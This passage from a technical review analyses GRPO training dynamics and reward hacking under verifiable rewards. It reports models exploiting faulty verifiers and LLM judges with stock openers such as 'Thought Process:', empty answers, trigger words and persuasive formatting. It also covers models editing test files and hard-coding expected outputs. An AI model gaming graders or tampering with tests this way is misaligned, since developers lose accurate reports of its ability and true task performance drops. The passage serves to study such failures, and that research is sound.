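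GRPO's settings also mattered a great deal. At eight tokens, with groups of 32, its final error was 37.6% with two passes over each batch and 1.1% with sixteen. The KL penalty in these runs held the policy near the version that had just produced the batch, rather than near a model from before training, as is usual. Kaddour calls this penalty GRPO's main stabiliser when rewards are sparse. Uniform groups supply no information about the reward, but they helped stabilise training under this penalty. Ignoring them raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%, apparently because revisiting them pulled the policy back after it had moved.

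Tests on language models are consistent with an explanation based on how rarely the model passes. On GSM8K, GRPO and target policy optimisation both scored about 85% to 87%. On a graph-colouring task, Qwen3-1.7B stayed near zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached a score of about 0.96 with target policy optimisation.

If each rollout is just "yes" or "no", passing and failing rollouts differ only in that word. The update can make either answer more or less likely, but it can't favour one way of reasoning over another, because the rollouts contain no reasoning to compare.

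If a model answers a yes/no question by tossing a coin, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong, so nearly every group produces an update, and each mark carries a full bit. The signal is close to its best by both measures, but every pass is luck. If the right answer is "yes", the update makes "yes" more likely for that question, which is correct but may amount to memorising the answer. This helps with new questions only if the network learns to use a feature of the question that predicts the answer, as the digit classifier did with its images. When the labels are unbalanced, the model can more easily learn a default answer. If "yes" is right for 70% of the training questions, for example, updates towards "yes" outnumber those towards "no", and the model can learn to say "yes" regardless of the question.

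Writing some reasoning before a random guess wouldn't help by itself, because GRPO would also reinforce whatever text happened to precede a lucky "yes". These accidents average out over many groups, but they add noise in the meantime. Experiments with multiple-choice questions show how strong this effect can be in real models. Short answers can therefore get a strong signal about which label to give but no direct signal about how to work it out, so the claim that they get little credit signal is wrong as it stands.

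### Dividing by answer length

The original GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length in tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token of a ten-token answer therefore gets a weight of 0.1, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets 0.001. With an advantage of −1, the weights are the same size but negative. Liu and colleagues conclude from this difference per token that the division favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

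Fatemi and colleagues object that this considers only the denominator, when a longer answer also has more terms in the sum above it. They are right about the answer as a whole, since a ten-token answer and a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage carry the same total weight. But Liu and colleagues' point still holds because it is about individual tokens.

Both papers find the same direction of effect. Fatemi and colleagues reach this result by analyzing the token that ends an answer. Training makes that token less likely when an answer fails, so the model tends to keep writing, and makes stopping there more likely when an answer passes. They also show that when two passing answers of different lengths start out about equally likely, training generally reinforces the first token of the shorter one more strongly.

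If the ending token makes failing answers grow longer, they should still tend to grow after the division by length is removed. In Liu and colleagues' runs, answers under ordinary GRPO kept lengthening even when the reward was improving more slowly, and Dr. GRPO curbed that growth. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

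For short answers, the first token matters most, because that is often where a model commits itself either to a bare answer or to working the problem out. Let q be the pass rate of answers that begin in a certain way, L their length and p the pass rate of the whole group. Combining GRPO's advantages with the length division gives an average push on the opening token of roughly

(1/L) · (q − p) / √(p(1 − p))

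The push on an answer is positive if answers of its kind pass more often than the group average, and negative if they pass less often. Length affects only the size of the push. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are two-token guesses that pass 50% of the time, and half are 200-token solutions that pass 75% of the time. The opening of a guess gets a push of about −0.13 and the opening of a solution about +0.0013, so training quickly discourages guessing. If the solutions pass only 25% of the time, both signs flip, and training moves just as quickly towards guessing. Dividing by length therefore makes the policy respond faster to whether bare answers pass more often than average, but doesn't favour them in general. This is a danger mainly for a model whose own working is less reliable than a guess.

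Answers can also become shorter without a reward signal. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every advantage was zero, which left only the KL penalty, and the model's outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When they used PPO on four problems of the same kind, with a reward of −0.5 for each failure, the answers grew longer. They suggest that short answers receive a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is incomplete, because a policy that starts at the reference model has no penalty to reduce until something else moves it away from that model.

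## Why training can favour a surface pattern over the skill

A verifier that passes both a sound solution and a wrong answer gives them the same mark, so the mark itself favours neither. The argument that training will still favour the surface pattern has four premises:

1. The verifier passes answers that contain the pattern, even when they are wrong.
2. The policy already writes such answers some of the time.
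3. At the start of training, they are more common than sound solutions.
4. Updates favour answers that pass and are already common.

If all four premises hold, the pattern spreads faster than the skill. Once nearly every answer passes, few groups of answers contain both passes and fails, so training can do little to undo the habit. Almost every practical verifier passes some wrong answers, so the argument depends mainly on what the policy writes and how updates work. The argument assumes that the pattern starts out more common than sound solutions, but a weaker premise would be enough.

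### How a common answer gets ahead

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, illustrate the effect with a policy that can give only three answers to a single prompt: a sound solution, a wrong answer that passes, and an answer that fails. The policy has one adjustable number for each answer, called a logit and written θ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(θₖ) by the sum of all three. If answer k has probability πₖ and mark rₖ, and J is the average mark, the gradient of J with respect to that answer's logit is

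πₖ (rₖ − J)

The factor rₖ − J raises answers that score above average and lowers the rest. The factor πₖ makes the change proportional to how often the policy already gives the answer, because training learns only from what it samples. Suppose 2% of answers are sound and 10% contain a trigger:

| Answer | Initial probability | Mark | Gradient on its logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound solution | 2% | 1 | 0.0176 |
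| Wrong answer with the trigger | 10% | 1 | 0.088 |
| Failing answer | 88% | 0 | −0.1056 |

The trigger answer's logit grows five times as fast as the sound solution's. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this leaves the ratio unchanged because on average it scales both gradients equally.

If the policy follows the exact gradient from this starting point, the probability of the sound solution also rises at first, doubling to about 4% by the time the trigger answer reaches 54%. It then falls, and when 98% of answers pass, only about 1.3% are sound. A developer who measured true accuracy early in such a run would see it improving.

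Real updates come from small groups, which can miss a rare answer altogether. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N rollouts produces an update without containing any of a chosen set of passing answers. If all passing answers together have probability μ and the chosen ones have probability τ, the chance is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

This takes the groups that miss the chosen answers and subtracts those in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. In the example, μ is 0.12 and τ is 0.02. With four rollouts, 40% of groups produce an update, and 32% produce an update but contain no sound solution, so four out of five updates reinforce only the trigger answer. That proportion is still 77% with eight rollouts, but falls to 27% with 64.

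*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general result for softmax policies trained with GRPO. If two answers earn the same reward, the more probable one is expected to pull further ahead, at a rate proportional to the difference between their probabilities. The paper studies how some correct solutions crowd out others, but the proof relies only on the rewards being equal, so it also covers a wrong answer that passes. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports the same tendency in a small network trained with GRPO and calls it rank bias.

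The effect comes partly from how a softmax policy represents the probabilities of answers, and Moya and colleagues caution that not every neural policy will behave like the example. A language model has no separate logit for each answer, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a large spillover of this kind. When fewer than 2% of Qwen3-8B's rollouts succeeded on a programming task, GRPO raised the log-probability of incorrect programs about three times as fast as that of correct ones. The correct programs had less room to rise because they were already more probable per token, but the rare passes had not taught the model to single them out.

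### When reasoning passes more often

The trigger answer in the example always passes. A guess usually passes only some of the time, so the factor rₖ − J can be negative, which makes guessing less common. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are guesses that pass half the time, and 10% use reasoning that leads to a pass 90% of the time. The average pass rate is 54%. In a large group, GRPO gives the reasoned answers an average advantage of about +0.72 and the guesses about −0.08. Training then makes guesses less common, even though they start out nine times as common as reasoned answers.

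Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, state the general case. Let c be the share of answers with sound reasoning, α their pass rate, β the pass rate of the others and σ the standard deviation of the marks. In large groups the average advantages approach

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

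Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues assume that it is, arguing that pretraining teaches models something about which steps lead to right answers. If a model's reasoning passes only as often as its guesses, both advantages are zero and training favours neither.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, apply the same idea to single steps. They define a step's task-advantage ratio as the chance of passing when the model takes the step, divided by the chance when it does not. In their simplified model, which selects among ready-made skills and learns only from passing answers, training makes a step more likely only if this ratio is above one. A correct step may fall short of that if the model usually gets the later steps wrong. They prove that a poor starting model can then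 settle on a wrong method even though it could have carried out the right one.

Frequency and pass rate can also favour different answers. If the trigger answer in the three-answer example passed only 60% of the time, its gradient would start at 0.052, still nearly three times the sound solution's 0.0184. But it would turn negative once the average pass rate rose above 60%, and the sound solution could then catch up if the policy still sampled it. If the trigger always passed, its gradient would never turn negative.

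### When wrong answers take a growing share of the passes

Moya and colleagues derive a condition that also covers policies whose answers share parameters. Let p be the probability that an answer passes, and let q, the hacked share, be the proportion of passing answers that are wrong. The condition also involves three gradients of log-probability with respect to the parameters: s_G for sound answers, s_H for wrong answers that pass, and s_N for failing answers. Moving the parameters along one of these gradients makes that kind of answer more likely.

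Training follows g, the gradient of the pass rate. Since passing answers are a mixture of sound and wrong ones,

g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]

Probabilities sum to one, so raising the pass rate also means lowering the failure rate, and g equals −(1 − p)s_N as well. Combining the two expressions gives

g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)]

The odds that a passing answer is wrong are q/(1 − q). Their logarithm changes at the rate (s_H − s_G) · g, which measures how far the update favours wrong passing answers over sound ones. Substituting for g gives

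rate = p(1 − p)[ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

The term q‖s_H − s_G‖², which Moya and colleagues call the hack bias, is never negative. Wrong answers that pass contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passes, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows.

The other term, (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N), is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours sound answers over failing ones also favours wrong passing answers over sound ones. Suppose a model's failing answers ramble, its sound ones are concise and its trigger answers are shorter still. An update towards shorter answers may then favour the trigger answers over the sound ones. Leakage is negative if learning to answer correctly moves the policy away from the trigger, and it can then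 outweigh the hack bias.

In the three-answer example, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is about 1.67, so the hacked share grows. In that example, it grows whenever more than half of the passing answers are wrong. The threshold may be higher or lower for other policies, and if leakage is positive, the hacked share grows no matter how small it is at the start. A trigger can therefore spread even if it initially produces fewer passing answers than sound solutions do.

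Accuracy doesn't always fall when the hacked share grows, because the pass rate may rise fast enough to make up for it. Moya and colleagues trained simple policies in which they could set the starting share exactly. When half of the passing answers were wrong at the start, accuracy fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it improved along with the verifier reward. A language model that they trained with GRPO also gained reward while losing accuracy. They prove that the verifier's marks are not, in general, enough to detect this divergence without also auditing answers for correctness.

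The condition holds exactly only for gradient flow, in which the policy changes continuously along the exact gradient of the average reward. Practical training takes finite steps based on sampled answers, usually with the Adam optimiser and sometimes with clipping or a KL penalty. Moya and colleagues also assume a fixed verifier, a fixed distribution of prompts and no false negatives. The condition describes the policy at one moment, averaged over prompts. The hacked share may therefore grow now and shrink later, or grow overall while shrinking on some prompts.

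### Whether the policy already writes the pattern

Training reinforces only answers that the model samples, so a loophole may go unused. In a small experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to evaluate sums from left to right, and the checker had a planted bug that made it also accept the total from treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the bug had no effect because the model never produced that total.

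The experimenter then printed the wrong total in the prompt as an earlier attempt's answer, included an example that copied such a total, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the model copied the wrong total every time and its accuracy dropped from 64% to zero. The next version of the checker required at least four lines of working but did not check them. The model could have written fake working and then copied the total, but it almost never did. Such answers reached 6% once and then fell, while accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

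The model learned only the obvious hack, and only after the prompt had demonstrated it. These were single runs on a very small model, so they are weak evidence of what a larger model would find without a demonstration.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave larger models a number puzzle and a test file they could edit. A model could solve the puzzle, or change the test or the problem so that a wrong solution passed. Such tampering differs from a surface pattern, but training can also reward it only if the model samples it. Only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to tamper from reinforcement learning alone.

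Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained the hack. During later reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. In a further test, three smaller models were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, and hacking began later when 5% of the examples contained the hack than when 10% or 20% did. Exposure to a hack before reinforcement learning can therefore determine whether a model learns to use it, although Llama's resistance shows that exposure is not always enough.

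### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested a wider range of errors on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens, so the tests were not limited to very short answers.

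The planted errors included random mistakes, rejection of correct answers in a common format, acceptance of near misses, and acceptance of any answer containing a chosen word. Egashira and colleagues then measured accuracy on 500 new problems, with 16 answers to each:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
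| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random grading errors mostly slowed training. Rejecting a format delayed training until the models learned to avoid that format. Systematic false positives did two kinds of lasting damage.

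Accuracy rose and then levelled off both with near misses and with "Certainly". Under the near-miss rule, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, so groups contained only passes and the advantages went to zero. The model kept the skill it had learned, but the surface pattern had removed the signal that would have improved that skill further.

The plateaus may also overstate how much arithmetic the models learned. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, raised untrained Qwen's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Some of the model's rise to 64.3% with "Certainly" may therefore reflect more consistent output.

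With "python", accuracy collapsed because the word changed the models' whole way of answering. They wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output. These answers were almost always wrong. For the sum above, one gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

To measure this association, Egashira and colleagues introduced conditional advantage. They score the answers in each group with a correct verifier, convert the marks to advantages, and average these over the answers that contain the trigger t:

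C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

S_t is the set of answers containing the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from a correct verifier. Suppose one of four answers is right. It gets about +1.73, and the wrong ones get about −0.58 each. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage (the average of A* over S_t) is about +0.58. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average, whether or not the trigger is the reason.

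They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases had appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the range of results:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
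| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct working and end in a plateau. When the conditional advantage was negative, common phrases led to collapse and rarer ones died out. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt's instructions without solving anything.

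In these runs, a pattern did not have to start out more common than correct answers to take over. About 16% of untrained OLMo's answers were correct, yet a phrase found in 12.8% of its answers took over. One likely reason is that the model can put the same phrase in every answer but has to work out each new sum. The phrase therefore competes with attempts at the sum, which pass about one time in six without the phrase, while an answer with the phrase always passes.

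The disappearance of "let me verify" is harder to explain. Egashira and colleagues say that the true reward does not reinforce such a phrase. But an answer containing it always passes and so never gets a negative advantage. The phrase must have declined because of updates to other answers. Perhaps reinforcing correct solutions without it made it less likely everywhere. That would mean negative leakage outweighed a small hack bias.

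Computing conditional advantage requires a correct verifier, which a developer whose verifier is faulty may not have. The experiment covered only a narrow range of frequencies, and a time limit stopped 18 runs before they reached the planned 300 steps.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar association with graded scores instead of pass-or-fail marks. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added a bonus for one planted feature per run. On an instruction-following task, hacking began around step 116 for chosen words, which were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and around step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers. Hacking occurred in only six runs, so other differences between the features could also explain the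 timing.

The one-sided near-miss rule did more damage than the two-sided one, especially to OLMo, although both raised the false-positive rate to nearly 100%. The two-sided rule rewards both overestimates and underestimates, so the errors may partly cancel, whereas the one-sided rule consistently pushes the model in one direction.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When only 80% of wrong answers containing "python" passed, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. Some patterns are also hard to produce consistently. When the verifier passed any answer whose length fell within a set range, the models did not learn to hit that range reliably, so the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%.

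Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating the faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten overcame most of the damage in the plateau cases. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the correct verifier on every other step. The model usually kept using the trigger even when accuracy recovered. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier passed them all and gave no training signal, so the model learned only on steps that used the correct verifier.

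### Rare words and competing tasks

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested much rarer patterns. The company, which offers hosted model training, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. It then counted the training steps until half of the stories contained the word:

| Rewarded word | Initial frequency | Steps until half the stories contained it |
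| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

At the start, only about one in five batches of 128 stories would have contained "Tuesday". It still spread, because each appearance earned a reward and made the next one more likely. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack's spread, but that no level of rarity is safe.

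That conclusion is too broad to draw from six words and one kind of prompt. The story task had no other constraints, so little competed with the hidden reward, and a story can include a given word without being spoiled. "Let me verify" was far more common in OLMo's answers than "Tuesday" was in Llama's, yet it disappeared when OLMo had sums to solve.

Prime Intellect's other experiments varied the competing task. The model had to write short texts that met conditions such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. Its reward was a weighted sum of its score on these visible conditions and a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the visible score required meeting every condition at once, which the model almost never did. This took 47 steps when only the easiest condition counted and 51 when meeting any one condition was enough.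 In both cases, the model already had a perfect visible score. When the visible score was an average that the model could still improve, it took 58 steps with all the conditions and 77 with seven of them.

Prime Intellect's explanation is that a moderately difficult task gives the model something else to learn. If every answer gets the same visible score, whether zero or full marks, only the hidden word distinguishes one answer from another. The mechanism is sound, but the evidence is weak, because the two moderate settings differ more from each other than the slower-hacking easy setting does from the 58-step setting. Hacking was fastest in the setting that required every condition at once, which is the closest to a sparse binary reward on a hard task.

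Adding a rule to the verifier to block the hack can make the hack more common. When Prime Intellect banned words containing the letter "v", the model used "silver" even more readily, although the word broke the rule. The ban also ruled out many ordinary words, so the visible score stopped improving sooner and the hidden bonus became the easier source of reward.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested how well a model's initial hacking rate predicts later hacking, using 325 GRPO runs on programming problems. Their models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, could pass by rewriting the tests or, in another version, by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. A small part of the reward was for code that compiled. They recorded when hacks made up at least half of the rollouts. Models with a higher initial hacking rate did not always reach this point sooner, and the same starting model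 reached it at very different times when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts.

More rollouts per problem could speed up hacking, probably because larger groups are more likely to contain a rare hack. This complicates the case for large groups, which are also more likely to contain a rare sound solution.

In the version with visible examples, faulty programs that happened to pass them were fairly common at first, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. The model can hard-code answers for almost any problem, whereas a faulty algorithm passes only when the examples happen not to expose its mistakes.

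Training on easy problems before hard ones also tended to make hacking appear earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with a hack the model has already found.

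## Cases in which training ended in stock phrases, bare answers or formatting

Experimenters planted most of the triggers described so far, but none of those in the runs below. The developers trained a model against a verifier they expected to work, and the model converged on a stock phrase, an empty answer, a bare result or a style of formatting. Some verifiers were language models that judged each answer against a reference, and these failed in different ways from the others, which were exact checks of the final result.

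### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, rather than GRPO, with normalised rewards and four rollouts per question. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94.26% with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen openers of this sort made up 99% of its answers. The judge passed about 90% of the answers, although the true reward was close to zero.

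Zhao and colleagues then measured how often other judges pass a response with no content. They submitted ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five benchmarks. Their prompt for general-purpose judges included the reference answer and told the judge to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | "Thought process:" on MATH |
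| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 55.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 10.8% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. For training, a judge's highest rate matters more than its average, because a policy can put the same phrase in every answer. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, has one of the lowest averages in the table, but it passed "Thought process:" on 87% of a set of competition problems. Larger judges are not always more reliable either, since Qwen2.5-72B passed about five times as many of these responses as Qwen2.5-7B.

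Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated a similar experiment with different random seeds, which gives a rough idea of how often such training goes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps on 500 MATH problems, with four rollouts per problem and Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 answers were false positives. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Across all twenty runs, 88% of the false positives were empty answers. Some of the others imitated the hidden text that frames a chat, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

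The average number of false positives passed 200 around step 200 on MATH and around step 100 on GSM8K. According to Gupta and Joshi, empty outputs became locked in at about 170 steps.

The runs counted as collapsed ended very differently, though. One GSM8K run had 5,629 false positives, and its final answers contained no words. The published counts imply that the judge passed about 76% of that run's answers, while only about 6% of all its answers both passed and were correct. The other two collapsed GSM8K runs had 236 and 275 false positives, and about 80% of their passing answers were correct. The MATH runs averaged 655 false positives with a standard deviation of 1,286, which implies that a single run had at least about 2,900 of the roughly 6,550 in total.

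Li and colleagues got different results with different judges. With Omni-Judge, which is specialised for mathematics, they saw no collapse. It rejected empty answers, and the small policy never produced the strings that do fool it. With General-Verifier, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the answers in each were false positives. The policy's solutions broke off before reaching a result, and the verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and approved it. A stronger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with the original judge. Its three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and on average 85% of the answers that passed were correct.

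These judges may be passing empty responses because a missing answer cannot contradict the reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. Consistent with their explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. But on a set of more general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause too.

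### Bare answers

An exact check of the final answer passes a correct answer even if the response shows no working. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO on copies of one hard geometry problem. A response containing only the boxed answer, 40, earned the full reward. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 over 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Accuracy on other problems fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on a set of American competition problems.

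The verifier correctly accepted 40 as the answer. With only one training problem, the model gets the same reward for remembering the answer as for working it out. The paper describes the result as consistent with reward hacking from "a poisoned training signal", but it could equally be called memorisation with a side effect, since the model also began to answer at once on problems it could solve only by working through them. If the intended task was to solve new problems, the result meets the definition of reward hacking, because the true reward fell while the model learned to pass its training problem.

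Training on one hard problem does not always do this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also reports separate runs on ten problems that the starting model had failed in eight attempts. Three of these runs never earned any reward. In the other seven, the pass rate on the training problem reached at least 98%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose in four of those seven, by up to 7.4 points, and fell in three, by up to 16 points. All twenty runs on easier problems raised MATH-500 accuracy. Among the seven runs that learned their hard problem, a developer could not have used the training reward alone to tell which had lowered accuracy.

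In some tasks a bare answer may be enough. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained models with eight billion parameters to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. When they applied DAPO directly, they saw "consistent reward hacking" and incomplete reasoning, so they fine-tuned the model on written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. The best model that explained its predictions reached 71.35% accuracy, while a model fine-tuned to output only the answer reached 77.1%.

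That result makes it less obvious that a model that drops its reasoning on this task is hacking the reward. For any model, this depends on whether the developer wanted only correct answers. Mule and colleagues also wanted explanations that a researcher could read.

The models also differed in their training, so the two accuracy figures do not show that reasoning was useless. The label-only model learned from about 10,600 labelled pairs, whereas the reasoning models started from at most a few thousand worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning. A fairer test would train two models with reinforcement learning on the same pairs, one that reasons first and one that answers at once. If they did equally well on new pairs, the reasoning added nothing to the predictions. If the model that answers at once matched the other only on the training pairs, it had probably memorised labels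 or found a shortcut, such as preferring the longer description.

### Longer answers in a persuasive format

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which the answers grew longer. Su trained models with GRPO on several mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, judged accuracy rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions not used in training.

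The model's factual knowledge had not improved, as measured by the share of its answers that contained the reference answer. Before training, 8.0% of answers contained it and the judge marked 5.3% correct. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, only 6.7% of answers contained it, but the judge marked 31.3% correct. Su's summary gives 6.7% as the share of answers marked correct that contained the reference answer, but the accompanying table shows that this share was about 15%. Su does not explain why the training curve reached 95% when the final sample gave 31.3%. By either figure, the judge marked many more answers correct than contained the reference answer, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

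The presentation had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers now had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The judge's scores were consistent. When Su ran it five times on the same SimpleQA answers, it marked between 32% and 34% correct each time.

To test whether formatting caused the higher marks, Su had GPT-4o restructure answers from several models without changing their content. On SimpleQA, the untrained model's judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the hacking model's rose by almost as much, 10 points. On HotpotQA, the hacking model's score fell by 4 points. Su argues that the hacking model barely benefited because its answers already had the format that the judge favours, which fits the HotpotQA result but not the SimpleQA one. When another model did the restructuring, the hacking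 model's score fell slightly on both benchmarks, while the other models gained 12 to 17 points.

The test shows that the judge favours structured answers, but formatting may not explain the whole effect. Restructuring the untrained model's answers closed only about half the gap to the hacking model's 31.3%. The invented context may also have influenced the judge, and a model that restructures an answer can add facts to it.

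Su reports that this happened in one of 16 runs, which covered four models and four reward mixtures. That count makes the exploit look rarer than it was, because four runs trained only on mathematics, where the question-answering judge gave no reward, and eight combined HotpotQA with other tasks. Of the four runs that trained only on HotpotQA, one learned the exploit. The other three used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

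### What the cases have in common

In the runs with a judge, the exploits worked on almost any question, as the planted phrases did in arithmetic. Producing "Thought Process:", an empty answer or a page of headers requires no knowledge of the subject. In the geometry run, by contrast, the answer 40 was correct for only one question. The model also began answering other questions without working through them, but it received no reward for doing so.

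The judges' errors also existed before training, and even a small model could exploit them, because it only had to produce an opener or an empty answer. All of these cases involved models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. The comparison between the two Qwen policies suggests that a model relies less on the exploit when it can earn more reward by answering correctly.

All the runs with a judge used a single pass-or-fail mark for the whole answer, with no comparison to a more detailed reward, so they cannot show that sparse rewards caused the hacking. There is more direct evidence that the judge was the cause. Li and colleagues kept the reward binary and saw results ranging from no collapse to collapse in every run, depending on the judge.

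### Answer length as a warning sign

Length is cheap to record, and in the geometry run it gave an early warning, since most of the shortening came before accuracy fell. How well it works in general depends on the verifier. On GSM8K, Li and colleagues also trained against a version of their judge that they had fine-tuned to reject known exploits. These eight of the twenty runs include the shortest and longest final answers with each judge:

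| Judge | Final answer length in words | False positives in 8,000 answers | Share of passed answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 5,629 | 7.3% |
| Original | 34 | 236 | 80.2% |
| Original | 40 | 275 | 81.2% |
| Original | 242 | 36 | 92.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 68 | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 37 | 19 | 98.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 47 | 15 | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 185 | 6 | 98.9% |

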